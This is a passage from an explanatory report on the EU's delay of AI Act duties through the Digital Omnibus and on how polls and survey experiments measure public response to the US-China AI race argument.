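The three cases Anjinho examined did not include the Digital Omnibus. In them, the Commission cited urgency, a term its rules do not define, to skip impact assessments and public consultations. For Omnibus I, it gave its departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment. It published the supporting evidence for the farm proposal only after legislators had approved the law, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*. Anjinho concluded that these and other failings together amounted to maladministration.

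The Digital Omnibus also lacked an impact assessment, but the Commission justified this by saying the changes were technical, and it did hold a public call for evidence. Anjinho's findings are therefore a reason to examine the AI proposal closely, but they do not settle whether the Commission handled it properly. When she closed the cases in June 2026, she was still worried that urgent law-making could become the norm. The Commission had suggested that "political context" could make a proposal urgent, which she considered too vague. The Commission could also use that criterion to treat the fear of losing an AI race as grounds for urgency.

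### Who gains from the delay

The delay gives any company that sells high-risk AI in Europe more time, wherever it is based. A company that puts a system on the market before the duties begin can also generally keep selling it afterwards without meeting them, until it significantly changes the system's design. A developer that starts selling its hiring program to private employers in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years.

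The Act applies equally to American, Chinese and European sellers, so postponing it does not by itself give European companies an advantage over foreign ones in Europe. It could help them indirectly, because a firm with 20 employees finds it harder than Microsoft to pay for lawyers and testing, and many of the small firms selling in Europe are European. The Commission once put the maximum cost at €10,000 per company, but has since admitted that several of its estimates may be too low. But a small firm that had already paid to be ready by August 2026 now competes with rivals that have not.

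Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) argues that the real winners from the roll-back are Google, Microsoft and Meta. The two campaign groups compared the Commission's texts with lobbying papers and found many similarities. They report that the digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying the EU rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Similar wording does not show who persuaded the Commission, especially since European manufacturers and telecoms companies also wanted a delay. Much of the groups' evidence concerns data protection rules, which the Commission wants to change through a separate law still under negotiation.

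American suppliers are still likely to do well. Many European firms build their products on American models and rent American computing power, so part of what they earn from selling more AI goes to the United States. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, welcomed the proposal but warned that "simplification alone will not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technologies". It asked public bodies to give preference to European suppliers.

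The delay leaves job applicants, borrowers and pupils without the Act's protection in decisions about them for another sixteen months. They still have rights under discrimination and data protection law, but an applicant who suspects a program is biased has a weaker case if nobody had to test or document it.

The Commission's AI Office also gained sole power to supervise many AI systems whose developer makes the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities had expected to oversee many of these systems. Google and Meta may prefer to deal with one regulator instead of 27, but that regulator can inspect their premises and fine them.

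### Recorded votes and executive orders

European legislators spent eight months on the Digital Omnibus, published their positions before negotiating, and removed or softened parts of the proposal that critics had attacked. Donald Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws needed no hearing or vote. A later president can cancel such an order with a signature, while changing the European dates again would require another law.

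Anyone can also look up how each member of the European Parliament voted. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that the centre-right, the Socialists, the liberals and most Greens supported the final deal, while most of the Left group opposed it. More than three-quarters of the abstentions came from three groups on the right that generally want less regulation, so the abstentions don't indicate support for the original timetable.

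The European procedure still had weak points. Negotiators settled the final text behind closed doors, finishing in the early hours of 7 May. The deadline put pressure on anyone with doubts, because rejecting the deal would have brought the high-risk duties into force in August without the standards. The final vote was on the whole package, so voting against the delay also meant voting against the ban on nudification apps.

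## What surveys show about the race argument and public opinion

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but many would accept stricter rules even if they put that lead at risk. Which attitude appears in a poll depends largely on the question asked. Only a few studies have tested whether arguments about China change people's opinions, and their results are mixed.

### Wanting to lead and paying for it

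People can call something important without giving anything up for it. A voter may rate both low taxes and good schools 10 out of 10, so a pollster who wants to know which she prefers has to make her choose.

Pollsters have asked Americans about the AI race with and without a trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) report how important people think it is for the country to lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on several possible aims of AI policy. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a comparison, published by Semafor, of support for different positions. Two other polls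 made people weigh the lead against caution. Swartz presents one by his polling firm, Change Research, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), and Goddard quotes one by Politico in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

| Source | Date | What people had to judge | Result | Who ran or paid for the poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025 | Importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more | RAND, from its own income and donations |
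| Jones | March 2026 | Guardrails, copyright and leading China, compared by popularity | Guardrails and copyright were more popular | Human Artistry Campaign |
| Swartz | April 2026 | Stricter rules or the lead | A majority chose stricter rules | Change Research; Swartz names no client |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | Importance of US leadership, in words | 43% said extremely or very important | Pew Research Center |
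| Goddard | September 2026 | Whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind is acceptable | Divided | Politico |
| Ortutay and Sanders | October 2026 | Importance of several government aims | About 80% for human control, slightly under half for competing with China | Associated Press and NORC |

RAND surveyed 2,000 adults and reported "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win. The survey can't show that, because respondents didn't have to say what they would accept in return for leading. It shows that 37 per cent chose 10 on a scale where 10 meant "critical to U.S. national interest". RAND also found that people who said they were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. It concluded that many of them want the technology's benefits more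 than they want to beat a rival.

Pew's 43 per cent is well below RAND's 72 per cent from a year earlier, but the surveys used different scales, so they can't show whether support for leading rose or fell. RAND's figure includes people who gave a score of 6, which is barely above the middle of its scale and so probably closer to Pew's "somewhat important", an answer that another 34 per cent gave. Including the "somewhat important" answers raises Pew's figure to 77 per cent. Counting only scores of 8 or more lowers RAND's to 56 per cent.

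In March 2025, Change Research polled 2,299 voters. A majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development, and a majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. In April 2026, the firm asked 2,702 voters to weigh stricter rules against the risk of losing the lead to China, and most again chose the rules. Swartz adds that Republicans opposed regulation more than other voters did, but more of them wanted it than opposed it.

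A forced choice also has weaknesses. It presents the trade-off as real, although many rules would reduce the American lead little or not at all. It leaves the size of the loss vague, so one person may imagine losing two weeks while another imagines permanent Chinese domination. A pollster who counts their answers together can't tell how much of the lead either would give up.

Some Americans don't think the United States leads in AI. In Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, although most specialists put the United States ahead. Another 18 per cent thought the two were level, and a third were unsure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead would see no loss in agreeing to give up the US lead, but might also be more anxious to speed up. People in other countries share this impression. The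 Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people by the London consultancy Public First, in which clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries put China ahead.

The Politico poll is the best sign that the race argument influences people who worry about AI. According to Goddard, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were divided on slowing down if the country might fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. The result looks less favourable to caution than Change Research's, perhaps because "slow down" sounds more drastic than "stricter rules", or because the two firms polled different people.

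The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned the poll in Semafor, is a coalition of creative organisations that includes actors, musicians and writers. It has an interest in showing that copyright is popular, and told politicians that the subject was "a vote-moving issue". Even if its figures are sound, they show only how many people support each position, not what those people would do if protecting copyright meant falling behind.

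The AP-NORC poll has a similar limit, but it is more useful because the same people rated every aim on the same scale. Respondents rated keeping AI under human control and protecting workers far above competing with China, and 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders also report that 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. He had opposed a slowdown because of China, but people could have disapproved for many other reasons, so the figure is poor evidence that they rejected his argument.

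Survey questions about safety can overstate support for caution, just as questions about leadership can overstate support for the race. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of people supported independent safety standards for AI companies in September 2026. That figure doesn't show how many of them would still want the standards if that meant every American model came out six months later.

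### Why random assignment matters

Polls like these record what people think, but they can't show that the race argument caused those opinions. In Pew Research Center's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent on the Democratic side. Trump may have persuaded his supporters, or he may talk about the race because they already agreed. People over 65 were also more than twice as likely as those under 30 to call leadership this important, so a television channel with an older audience would seem to persuade its viewers even if it had no influence on them.

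Random assignment removes this difficulty. A researcher randomly selects who reads a message about China, then asks everyone the same question. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in age, party and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The message is then the only systematic difference between them, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the researcher can attribute the difference to the message.

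America's New Majority Project, former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich's polling project, used a weaker method. It asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or ones that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. It then asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader and repeated the question.

| Preferred policy | Before considering China | After |
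|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Development as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |

A shift of 14 points is large, and some of it is probably real. But people who have just heard about a threat can guess what answer the pollster expects. Others may change their answer because they think being asked again means they should reconsider. To separate these effects from the argument's effect, the pollsters needed a second group who answered twice without hearing about China. If support for speed had risen by five points in that group, the argument would account for only nine of the 14.

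People also heard only the race argument. In a real debate, an opponent would have raised accidents, lost jobs or the weak link between regulation and the lead over China. Even so, limits remained 17 points more popular than rapid development. The project advised readers that the Chinese threat could "soften support for restrictions", but acknowledged that rapid development was still a minority position. It also found that 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Advocates of an international slowdown would have to overcome that distrust, whatever people think of American rules.

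### Zhang and Dafoe's experiment

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a randomized survey experiment on messages about an AI arms race. They worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, and published the results in January 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment, and its *Appendix B* gives the full texts and responses.

All 2,000 Americans in the sample first read that, according to leading analysts, "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. Each of the others also read one of three messages:

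- Nationalism: the government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, and should work with technology companies on military systems. The text quoted a leaked memo by a national security official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- War risks: both countries might deploy military AI that they can't fully understand or control. The text quoted Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
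- Common humanity: the same dangers, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also said that well-managed AI could serve the good of the world.

Everyone then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some US advantages.

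| Message | People | Agreed with investing | Agreed with cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalism | 505 | 48% | 46% |
| War risks | 493 | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 51% |

The nationalist message, which is the closest to the race argument, did not raise support for military investment. Only the warning about war had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe reported that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, which makes the effect sound much larger than it appears in the table.

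The figure is a relative change in an average score. The researchers counted "strongly agree" as 2, "strongly disagree" as −2 and the other answers in between, and assigned the overall average to people who answered "don't know". The average score was about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 among people who read the warning. The drop of roughly 0.16 is about 27 per cent of 0.61, but only 4 per cent of the scale's four-point range. The share of people who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 per cent. GovAI's *Executive summary* calls the effect a slight decrease.

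Even this result could be a fluke. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons. If no message had any effect and each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about one in four. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, Zhang and Dafoe had registered their analysis in advance. This kept them from choosing a convenient method after seeing the answers, but it doesn't rule out a chance result.

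A bigger problem with using the experiment to test race framing is that the control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe found that a nationalist argument added very little when people already had the race in mind, but they did not measure the effect of hearing about the race for the first time.

That may help explain why America's New Majority Project found such a large shift. Its respondents gave their first answer before the pollsters brought up the Chinese threat. The first mention of China might change many answers, and a longer argument might change few more. The two studies also asked about different things, one about faster AI development and the other about more military AI, and a person can want either without the other.

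In 2018, people did not treat competition and cooperation as opposites. Across the whole sample, support for military investment was almost unrelated to views on cooperation (a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean perfect opposition). The same attitude appears in the recent polls, in which many people want both a lead in AI and stricter rules.

### What later experiments add

State legislators have more influence over AI law than most survey respondents. In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. They varied the emails at random, so that some told a story, some gave expert information and some only introduced the think tank (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*). The emails also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories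 about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about growing competition between the United States and China and another about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

The researchers measured engagement by counting how many offices clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. Compared with the plain introduction, stories raised engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent. Competition and ethics attracted equal interest, regardless of the legislator's party.

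This counts against the idea that China is especially likely to catch a legislator's attention. But clicking on a link doesn't show how a legislator would vote. One who reads about Robert Williams may want to restrict facial recognition, while one who reads about China may want to fund it, and both would count as equally engaged.

An experiment in China provides the most direct evidence that talk of an AI race can benefit companies. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded randomly chosen internet users of either the competition with America over AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These reminders made people more willing to share their personal data with private companies and more likely to see data as key to Chinese companies' success in AI. The effect was strongest among men and people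 with a college education, and Lee and colleagues think nationalism probably explains it.

Critics of the race argument would expect this result, because people were willing to share something valuable with a company after being reminded of a foreign rival. However, the participants only said what they would share. Americans might react differently, since many distrust their own technology companies.

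For the largest recent experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose between invented proposals for AI rules, shown in pairs. The researchers randomly varied whether the rules favoured innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so they could measure how much each feature affected people's choices. The experiment did not include the AI race.

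People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those that put innovation first. That 12-point gap was around four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. People in China also leaned towards safety, but that result could have been due to chance. The preference for safety was just as clear when the rules concerned warfare, where the case for racing is most serious.

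The proposals didn't mention a rival, though, and giving up "innovation" is much less alarming than giving up a lead over China. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs still favoured safety, but less strongly than everyone else. Many politicians and their advisers come from this group, so they may underestimate how much caution the public wants.

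### What no study has measured

No published experiment appears to have tested the main criticism of race framing, that it makes people less attentive to who gains power and money. Willingness to share data comes close to measuring this, but people can share their data while knowing who profits from it.

A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could give people a short article about a real governance change, such as the proposed ban on state AI laws, adding a paragraph about China for a random half and a paragraph of the same length on a neutral subject for the rest. Everyone would then write down questions for the bill's sponsor and say who would make decisions about AI if it passed. If the readers of the China paragraph asked less often about companies, or were less able to say who would decide, the charge would have good support. Researchers could also run a version for legislators,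 modeled on the Schiffs' emails, and count how many offices open a document about who benefits.

bin Oslan (2025), in *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, has already used a related design on 3,281 Americans. They read about a possible conflict with China, and the experiment examined their support for civil liberties. It did not concern AI, but someone could adapt it to ask whether fear of losing the AI race makes people accept fewer hearings or more secrecy.

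Researchers could also measure how much delay to American AI people would accept for a given rule. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals did not include an expected delay, but future surveys could specify one, such as two weeks, three months or a year.

It is also unclear how long any effect lasts. People in these experiments read a text for a minute or two and answered at once. Voters have heard about the race for years from politicians, companies and advertisements, and have heard the replies too. Change Research's similar results in 2025 and 2026 suggest that another year of these messages didn't eliminate support for rules. But both the question's wording and the news about AI changed between the two polls.

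A survey of voters also cannot show how the race argument affects the few people who make a decision, such as Trump when he called off the order on testing new models.
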